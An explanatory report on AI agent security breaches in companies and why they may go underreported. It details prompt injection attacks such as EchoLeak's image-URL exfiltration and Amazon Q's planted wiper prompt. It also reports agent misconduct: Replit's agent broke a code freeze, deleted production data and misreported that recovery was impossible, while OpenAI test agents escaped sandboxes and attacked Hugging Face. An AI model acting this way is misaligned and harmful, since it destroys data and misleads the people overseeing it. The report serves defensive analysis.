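# Security breaches caused by AI agents in companies, and why companies may underreport them

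## AI agents in companies and what counts as a breach

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer email, search internal databases, change software and book travel. To do this work, agents need access to the systems where a company keeps its data, and that access makes them a security problem. Agents that could look up customers' files have sent them to the wrong people, and agents that could tidy databases have emptied them. It is hard to establish how often this happens without becoming public, partly because people use the words "agent", "incident" and "breach" to mean different things.

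### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies to a message with text, and the person who reads it decides what to do next. The language model inside an agent also produces only text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to search a mailbox, fetch a record or send a message. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. A person may start the loop with one instruction, but an incoming email can also start it without any instruction from a person.

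For example, an insurer's claims department might run such an agent to answer customers' emails. When an email comes in, the program gives the model the email's text, the insurer's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model requests a search for the sender's policy, and the program runs the search and returns the customer's record. The model then writes a reply to the customer's question and requests that it be sent. The program sends it without any employee having read the customer's email, the record or the reply.

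The insurer bought the product in which the agent runs from a platform vendor, and the language model inside that product comes from a third company, the model provider. The insurer is the deployer, the company that uses the agent in its own operations. One day the agent receives a malicious email that looks like a claim but contains text that the agent reads as data and then follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent looks up 5,000 customer records and emails them to an address outside the company.

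*Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes two sorts of credentials an AI agent may use to log in to systems: a person's own, for instance to open that person's mailbox, or machine credentials that belong to a company account. Some agents get the same access more crudely, by viewing the user's screen and moving the cursor. An agent with an employee's credentials can do everything the employee is permitted to do, including things nobody intended the agent to do. For example, a claims handler with permission to open any customer's file will open a few dozen in a day, but an agent with the same permission can open thousands. The AEPD warns that attackers can use an agent with broad permissions to move from one system to the next, and that machine accounts multiply until a company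 struggles to audit or revoke them.

An agent can also leak data through its calls to outside services. Every call sends something out of the company, even if it is only a search query, and the user may never see what was sent. The AEPD treats these calls as partial outputs that can carry personal data. An agent can therefore expose a customer's data during a task even if its final answer looks fine.

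The deployer decides how much of this the agent does without a person. On the AEPD's scale of autonomy, the agent may only propose actions for a person to carry out, share the work with a person, act but consult someone or wait for approval, or act while a person only watches. The insurer let its agent send email without approval. An approval step might have kept the 5,000 records from being sent, if the employee approving the email had checked the attachment.

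The border between agents and other AI systems is blurry. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They list several differences between agents and other AI systems, such as the long sequence of steps and the direct effects on connected services, but concede that none is strictly unique to agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, looks like a chatbot to its user but retrieves emails in the background. For such cases, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, counts the agent as having acted if the system made the consequential request and no human choice came in between.

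### Breach, incident and vulnerability

Security specialists classify damage to data by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data, integrity means that nobody alters it improperly, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it. Mailing out 5,000 records damages confidentiality. If the insurer's agent had overwritten the bank details in a claims file, it would have damaged integrity, and if it had deleted the file, it would have damaged availability. From here on, "breach" means an event that, without authorisation, exposes, alters or destroys data or systems or makes them unavailable.

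If an AI agent wipes a customer database during routine maintenance and no copy exists, the company has had a personal data breach under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, even if nobody outside the company saw the data. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to ..." of personal data, or their unauthorised disclosure, or unauthorised access to them. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, treats accidental deletion as a loss of availability. The loss is permanent if the company cannot restore the data, for example from a backup. The EDPB adds in a footnote that a security incident does not require an attack from outside, because a company's own processing can also violate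 security principles.

A breach can pose a high risk to people even when the data is backed up. *Personal data breaches* (2025), the EDPB's plain-language summary of the rules, gives the example of a hospital whose data an attacker encrypted. Investigators confirmed that no data had left the hospital, and the hospital could restore everything within days. It still had to cancel or postpone surgery in the meantime, and the EDPB rates the risk to patients as high.

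The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. An agent that deletes a company's source code may do serious damage without causing a breach under the GDPR.

US federal usage differs in defining a breach by access to personal information. In the security glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, a breach occurs when someone other than an authorised user accesses, or may have accessed, personal information, or when an authorised user accesses it for an unauthorised purpose. A deletion in which nobody views the data fits this definition poorly. The clause about authorised users suits agents better because it covers misuse through a valid login, although it was presumably written with human users in mind. The wording comes from guidance for federal agencies and does not by itself bind private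 companies.

The term "incident" covers every breach and many events that are not breaches. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide for organisations, takes its definition from a federal statute. The definition includes any occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as any violation of security policy. If a mail filter had blocked the insurer's outgoing message, the insurer would have had an incident but arguably no breach. The guide's seven examples of incidents all involve an attacker, although the definition does not require one. A company that trains its staff on examples like these may not think to log an agent's own mistake as a security incident.

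A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to a breach, whether or not anyone has used it. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, also lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes. This breadth matters for agents because in the insurer's case every line of code may work as its programmers intended. The weakness comes from letting one agent read email from strangers, look up records and send mail. Each of these abilities is fairly harmless on its own. The AEPD says more generally that adding up the weaknesses of an agent's components underestimates the total, since the components can create new weaknesses when they interact.

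### Demonstrated and realised harm

Much of what is publicly known about the security of agents comes from researchers who attack products on purpose. They find vulnerabilities, which news coverage tends to confuse with breaches. Kumar and colleagues use two cases from the summer of 2025 to distinguish the two. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the user clicking on it, an attack they named EchoLeak. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer from EchoLeak, although the paper on it has "real-world" in its title. They coded the harm as "demonstrated", meaning that researchers had shown it was possible on a real product but there was no real victim. The harm in the Replit case counts as "realised" because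 a real party lost data.

In the registry, 285 records come from research demonstrations or from responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw to the vendor so that it can be fixed. Only five of these involved realised harm, including a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it. The remaining 202 records are attacks and attempted attacks in the field, or failures with no attacker, and 179 of them involved realised harm.

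Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This percentage is not a failure rate, because Kumar and colleagues had no count of agents in use to divide by. It also depends heavily on who publishes, rising to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that bears on what they chose to collect and how they labelled it. The registry is good evidence that certain kinds of breach happen, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

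Pustozerova and colleagues likewise note that research on attacks against AI systems is extensive, while documented cases from real operations are relatively few. They attribute this to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. They may well be right, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before many companies had agents worth attacking. The other possible explanation is that companies have had such breaches and kept them quiet, and a list of public cases can't distinguish between the two.

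### Whose agent it was

"A breach caused by an AI agent" can describe three different situations. In the insurer's case, the company's own agent failed. The insurer chose the agent's permissions, can look up what the agent did in the logs, and may be the only party that knows an agent was involved.

An attacker can also use an agent to search a company's network for weak points and exploit them, even if the company uses no AI itself. The intrusion looks much like any other, and the company may never learn that an agent chose the steps.

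A breach can also occur when another organisation's agent gets into a company's systems without anyone at that organisation intending it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such breaches, the organisation running the agent has the best record of what happened, so the victim depends on it for an explanation.

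The situations can overlap. Even if an attacker's agent had written the malicious email to the insurer, the breach would still count as a failure of the insurer's own agent, because the records left through access the insurer had given that agent. The rest of this report is mainly about breaches through a company's own agent, which are also the ones a company can most easily keep private.

### Who may hear of a breach

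Suppose an employee of the insurer notices the 5,000 records in the log of outgoing mail. The employee first has to report the breach inside the company. The EDPB advises organisations to report a breach to a level of management that can deal with it, and in a serious case that includes the board, which may have to decide whether to switch the agent off.

The platform vendor comes next, and it can pass the information on to the model provider. Other customers of the vendor may be running the same agent with the same weakness, and only the vendor can fix the product for all of them. Information can also come from the vendor. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may spot malicious activity before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them.

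Under the GDPR, the regulator can order a company to inform the people affected. Those people, here the insurer's customers, can watch for fraud only if they know that their records were exposed. Investors want to know what the breach will cost. The public includes other companies considering buying the same platform, and journalists, who sometimes learn of incidents from sources other than the company's press office.

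Disclosure means any act that makes a breach known outside the company. Notification is narrower and means reporting the breach to a regulator, to a customer or to the people affected. Nelson and colleagues distinguish notification from public statements and from the voluntary exchange of threat information between companies. Telling the board is neither disclosure nor notification, and a company can tell one outside audience without telling the others. The insurer could write to all 5,000 customers about "an email error", file a matching report with the regulator and leave the agent out of both. The customers and the regulator would then know about the breach, but counts of breaches involving AI agents would not include it.

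## Breaches in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions

The attacker in the insurer's case needed only a message that the agent would read, not a password or malware. Attackers can also reach an agent by tampering with software that the company installs for it, such as an extension or a tool.

### How prompt injection works

Developers call the model's whole input the context. In the insurer's case, it holds the standing instructions, the list of tools, the customer's email and any records the agent has looked up so far. The program labels these parts by origin, but the labels do not isolate them from one another. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that the model receives the whole context as one stream of text and has to infer which parts carry authority. Developers train models to rank the deployer's instructions above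 a user's, and a user's above anything in a retrieved document. This makes attacks harder, but the ranking is a learned tendency and can fail on wording that the training did not cover.

Web forms have long had a similar problem. An attacker types a database command into a form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can guard against this by checking that the input has the expected structure. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that this remedy does not work for prompts because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

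Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested how well models keep to the ranking. They gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then chatted directly with each model to try to get the code, and succeeded with 296 of them. An outsider usually can't chat with a company's internal agent and has to plant the text in something the agent will read, which specialists call *indirect* prompt injection. The test also counted a model as failing if it revealed the code once, however many attempts that took. The results show that the ranking is weak in most models, but they give little indication of how often one malicious email would work.

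Attacks also succeed against the newest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor assesses the risks of AI vendors, so it has a commercial interest in such results. However, Gavish (2026), from Google's security team, also writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

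An agent that follows a stranger's instruction leaks nothing if it has nothing to give away. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes a leak possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some way to send data out. The insurer's agent had all three, and the attack on it ran as follows:

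1. The attacker sends an email that looks like a claim, and the program adds its text to the context.
2. The model treats part of the email as an instruction and requests a search for customer records.
3. The program runs the search with the agent's credentials, which allow it, and adds the records to the context.
4. The model requests an email with the records attached, and the program sends it.

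Malicious text can also reach an agent through channels other than email. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list two such cases. In 2024, a message in a public Slack channel led Slack's assistant to expose data from private channels. In 2025, a bug report on the code platform GitHub led a developer's assistant to publish the contents of private repositories.

### What it costs to block a leak

The insurer could stop the leak by taking away any one of the three conditions, but each choice makes the agent less useful.

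A company could keep untrusted text out by letting its agent read only messages from employees, but an agent bought to answer customers could then no longer do so. Microsoft faced a milder version of this trade-off with its Copilot assistant. According to Reddy and Gujral, it reportedly added options that stop Copilot from reading external communications in some contexts, so Copilot may miss relevant information.

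If the insurer instead removed the agent's access to private data, the agent could explain what a flood policy covers but could not tell a customer whether a claim had been paid. A compromise is to let the agent open only the file of the customer who wrote in, so that a successful attack exposes one record instead of 5,000. The surrounding program has to enforce this limit, because an instruction to the model is more text in the context, and an attacker can try to override it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also advise enforcing critical rules outside the model.

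To stop an agent from leaking data, a company has to have an employee check and send the agent's replies, which takes staff time. The company also has to find every other way data could leave, including search queries to outside services and the web addresses of images.

Separating data from instructions inside the model would avoid these drawbacks, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. Filters for suspicious wording and labels on external text lower the risk but don't eliminate it.

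The three conditions apply only to leaks. An agent that reads email from strangers and can delete records can do damage even if it has no way to send data out. To prevent that, the insurer would have to restrict what the agent may delete.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the email and files that the employee has permission to open. Outsiders can't question Copilot, but they can send the employee an email, which Copilot can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a way to steal data with a single email, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's published account.

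The email looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft's classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, but it let the attackers' instructions through because they were phrased as requests to the human recipient. The attackers also included an instruction not to mention the email in any answer. The email then sat in the mailbox, and the employee did not have to open it.

When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it searched the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and added them to the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The attackers' email was among the results, so the context held both their instructions and the company's confidential material. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never clicked on anything malicious. The retrieval did take place in a session the user had started, as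 Kumar and colleagues point out, so an employee who never used Copilot was not exposed.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attackers used the address of an image to get confidential text out of the company. When an app displays an image from the web, it sends the image's address to a server, and the server's owner can read that address in the logs, including any company text it contains.

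Microsoft had anticipated this too, and Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual link notation and missed a less common one. The app also blocked images from domains outside an approved list, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The app therefore contacted Teams, and Teams requested an address on the attackers' server that contained the stolen text. At most, the employee saw a broken image in the answer.

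Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim published its research. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, and Reddy and Gujral conclude that private reporting prevented harm.

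Microsoft was well placed to look for victims, because the data would have passed through its Teams service, but outsiders can't check what it found. Customers had little chance of noticing anything, since the attackers had designed the email to leave no trace in Copilot's answer. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim reported it.

A year later another research team got data out of the same product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks on a link. Part of the link's text ends up in Copilot's prompt, and the attack then uses two conventional web flaws to send the data out. The researchers could obtain emails, files, meeting details and one-time login codes. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the link pointed to a genuine Microsoft domain, which made it harder for phishing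 filters to catch. Microsoft has patched this flaw as well. Keeping external email away from Copilot would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instructions came in through the link.

### Web forms in Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Copilot comes ready-made, but many companies build their own agents on a vendor's platform, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Agentforce from Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer and sales records. In April 2026 the security company Capsule Security disclosed a flaw in each of these two platforms. An attacker could exploit either flaw through a web form.

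The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, involved forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents inside a company. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), an attacker could fill in a form so that the agent would email customer data to an address the attacker chose. The Salesforce flaw, PipeLeak, involved the form that potential customers use to ask a company to contact them. Anyone could submit it without logging in. The agent followed the instructions in the form and emailed out other potential customers' details. Agents of this kind meet all of Willison's conditions in normal use, since their job is to read what strangers write, look up customer records and send messages.

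Microsoft handled ShareLeak as a conventional vulnerability. Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 and catalogued it as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The one-sentence catalogue description, reproduced in stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), mentions the exposure of sensitive information to an attacker who has not logged in, but does not mention an agent or prompt injection.

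Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times (2026), which summarises a VentureBeat report. Salesforce also made human confirmation the default before an agent sends email. According to Capsule, Salesforce had neither assigned a CVE number nor issued a public advisory by the time the research came out. A company that relied on the CVE catalogue to learn of flaws in its software would therefore have missed PipeLeak, although it would have found ShareLeak there.

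TechTarget reports criticism that requiring human confirmation undermines the agent's autonomy. It does, but it also prevents the agent from sending data out without a person's approval. The complaint is really about the staff time that Salesforce's customers must spend on this protection.

Claw Times also writes that Microsoft's "four-month-old patch" did not fully prevent data from leaking. The patch was three months old by the article's own dates, and Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched, so the claim needs better support. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), whose title suggests that customers lost data. However, its AI-generated summary describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered. The evidence supports two demonstrations,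 which a count based on headlines would record as breaches.

Researchers had compromised agents on both platforms before. In September 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma had found in Agentforce and rated 9.4 out of 10. The attacker entered text in the description field of a Salesforce contact form, much as in PipeLeak. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers built an agent in Copilot Studio and got it to email out entire customer records with no human involved. Microsoft fixed that flaw within two months. Each fix seems to have blocked one route of attack but left the underlying weakness in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams compromised agents within ten days in July 2026, through what she considers the same flaw. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

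### Malicious and altered components

A company rarely builds an agent from scratch. It may connect the agent to a tool server, a program that offers the agent tools such as database search. It may install an extension that puts a coding agent inside a programmer's editor, or download packages of code. Some agents also load "skills", files with instructions for a particular kind of task. An attacker who controls any of these components can run code directly, as older malicious software does, or supply text that the model will follow. Screening messages from strangers does not help, because the company chose the component and the agent needs to follow some of its text, such as the instructions in a skill.

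In July 2025, an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, reached customers' machines. The assistant is available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and its source code is public. A person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the code on 13 July and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives a compatible account. An access token in the system that builds the extension had broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used it to add malicious code, and the next release, version 1.84.0 of 17 July, automatically included it.

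The planted text told the assistant to delete the user's local files and then cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The attacker presented the deletions as a cleaning task. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so nothing was deleted. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the code changed nothing in any customer's environment. It withdrew the release and told customers to install version 1.85.0.

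SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations. That figure covers the extension's whole history, so presumably far fewer people received version 1.84.0. Amazon had a breach, because someone altered its code without authorisation. Its customers narrowly avoided harm, but not because of their own defences. If the altered code had run, customers would have seen their own coding agents delete their files with valid credentials, and might well have concluded that the agents had made a mistake.

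According to BeyondMachines, the attack became prominent after the attacker contacted 404 Media, hoping to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines also calls Amazon's initial response opaque. Amazon's bulletin is dated 23 July, six days after the release.

Companies can reduce this risk by delaying updates until someone has reviewed them, although this also delays security fixes. They can also limit what a coding agent may delete without approval. These measures protect less against an attacker who bypasses the agent and steals its credentials, as in the 2025 thefts through Salesloft's Drift chat agent.

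### Injection attempts on the public web

Researchers carried out the attacks on Copilot, Copilot Studio and Agentforce. To find out what attacks other people are attempting, several groups have searched the public web for text aimed at AI systems.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its staff looked for typical phrases, had Google's Gemini model sort the results by intent, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of what they found was fairly harmless. Some site owners had left pranks for AI assistants, while others wanted to shape summaries of their pages, promote their business or keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google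 judged these malicious instructions unsophisticated and saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so they may have risen from a very low base.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages. Only 13 were meant to extract data, of which nine targeted the system's own instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 contained destructive or similar commands. Both kinds were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which often have access to user data and internal systems.

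The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these injections and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the instruction in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models whose internals are not public followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

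These rates are little evidence of how often a determined attack on a company would succeed. The injections were mostly crude, and the models had no tools and only had to write a summary. Some rates were also low partly because the pages were too long for the model to process. An attacker who had studied a particular product, as Aim had studied Copilot, would probably succeed more often.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reaches a more alarming conclusion from a much smaller set of examples. Sewani is a researcher at Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against web pages containing such injections. Forcepoint published the article on 22 April 2026, a day before Google's. The article describes ten live websites, whose instructions included handing over access keys, deleting what may have been a backup folder, making a $5,000 payment and redirecting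 donations. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon and that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the article documents no agent that carried out an instruction and no victim. Some of the examples also look like jokes or puzzles. One asks for a poem about corn, and another refers to a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking game.

Microsoft identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that were trying to bias AI assistants' recommendations for commercial gain. Such manipulation could distort a purchasing decision without exposing any data.

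These searches show that people plant instructions for AI systems on real websites, and that few of the ones found so far are serious attempts to steal data. They cannot establish how many companies have suffered a breach, because a page containing an injection looks the same whether or not an agent has ever acted on it. The searches also miss the channels that matter most for a company's own agent. Someone who wants the insurer's records will write to its claims address or fill in its contact form, and neither message appears in a public archive. Khodayari and colleagues add that a site can show malicious text only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else.

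The web archives also stop early in 2026, so they don't capture any later improvements in attackers' methods. Google expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents to automate their work. By August, criminals were developing injection tools aimed specifically at AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

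## Breaches in which nobody attacked the agent

An AI agent can also cause a breach while doing the job its user gave it. Suppose the insurer asks its agent to remove duplicate customer files, and the agent deletes the only file of a customer who shares a name and birthday with someone else. The program carries out the deletion because the agent has permission to delete files. A filter for prompt injection finds nothing because the only instructions came from the insurer.

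Failures of this kind caused much of the actual harm on the public record. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which harmed a real party. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found no attacker in most of the incidents with real-world harm that they collected for *Replication of Agentic Security Events*.

### How an assigned task goes wrong

Wang and colleagues sorted incidents by why the agent's action did harm. Most harmful cases without an attacker fall under four causes.

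In a *wrong target* breach, the agent performs a reasonable action on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount. For example, in February 2026 an agent that was supposed to delete some duplicates deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform.

*Unchecked authority* means that the agent does roughly what the user asked but takes a high-impact step that a human process would limit or require someone to confirm. Wang and colleagues use this label only when no other cause fits. Their example is a group of coding agents that published internal screenshots for colleagues to review.

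In *goal overreach*, the agent pursues its goal by going beyond the scope of its task, for instance by tampering with a test or escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this definition. OpenAI was evaluating agents' hacking skills, and some agents had an impossible task. They looked for ways to cheat and found that they could reach agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a shared board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had directed them to.

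*Instruction disregard* means that the agent breaks an explicit rule from its user or owner. This can happen without anything like a decision to disobey. One user told a personal assistant running on OpenClaw, an agent program, only to suggest which emails to delete. When the program shortened the agent's context to make room, it dropped that instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

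The causes overlap, so Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Replit's agent, for example, broke a rule against making changes, but it could destroy live data only because the development work and the live app shared a database. The choice of cause may affect whether a company looks for a more obedient model or moves the database.

### Replit and SaaStr

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his company, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of "rogue changes" and invented data, but still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. By SaaStr's count,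 it contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a protective measure meant to prevent any change to production systems. But according to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce one. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), an archived news report, also describes an instruction not to change code without permission.

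According to SaaStr's account of the deletion, some database queries came back empty, and the agent "panicked" and ran destructive commands. "Panicked" explains little about why the agent ran them. The commands reached live data because the preview and development versions of the app used the production database, which SaaStr had assumed was separate.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. In posts quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups. SaaStr got its data back, but says the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. SaaStr calls the answer deception, though it also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that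 information, the agent could have made up the answer without intending to deceive.

Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and gave it access to the documentation. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

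### DataTalks.Club

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who maintained the platform, described how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

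Grigorev had been moving a different website to AWS using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep this site's setup separate from the course platform's. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and started creating them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

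Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said it would switch to Terraform's destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS's own tool. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it. The command deleted the resources listed in the state file, which were now the platform's real database, network and servers, and it also deleted the automated backups.

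Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but the agent could destroy the platform only after Grigorev supplied the old file, which he did to make the cleanup safer.

To get a faster response, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

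Grigorev blames himself for the incident. He had followed the work and read the agent's announcement, which sounded plausible, but he did not check the list of resources to be deleted. According to his timeline, the destroy command ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's request for confirmation. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up a daily test that restores a backup.

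### Internal screenshots on public GitHub pages

Agents have also exposed data when nobody attacked them. On 29 September 2026 the security vendor Glow published *PixelLeak*, which describes more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations. Markovic (2026) reported the same figures a day later in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, so the article is not a separate count. Glow has a commercial interest in the problem and does not name the organisations.

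A developer asked an agent to make a routine change to how a page looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for the colleagues who would review it. A person can attach images through GitHub's website, but the agents worked through a text-based command line that lacked this function. Images stored in a private repository, a project folder with restricted access, would not display in the review either, so the agents created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

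Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and an invented game. In its reasoning, the agent correctly identified the technical obstacle and concluded that it should host the images elsewhere. Anyone could then see the screenshots, including the reviewers. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the exposed images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within about a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of unreleased features.

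The exposed images were hard for the companies to notice. In 93% of the cases, they were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Ordinary scanners for leaked secrets read text, so they miss a password or customer record in a picture. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow contacted the company. Glow's search shows that the images were exposed, but it is much harder to tell who downloaded them.

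Companies can label emails as confidential and set a rule that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from using them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content. In early 2026, however, a fault caused Copilot Chat to process labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite such rules. Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, and has since deployed a fix.

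The emails were in the users' own folders, so the fault may not have shown them to anyone who couldn't already read them. But it still defeated a control that companies relied on. Wang and colleagues exclude such platform flaws from their experiments because the agent makes no harmful decision in these cases.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

When an agent deletes a database, the public usually learns the outcome and one explanation for it. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI to test such explanations. It recreates the reported situation offline and runs agents in it with and without the hazard blamed for the outcome.

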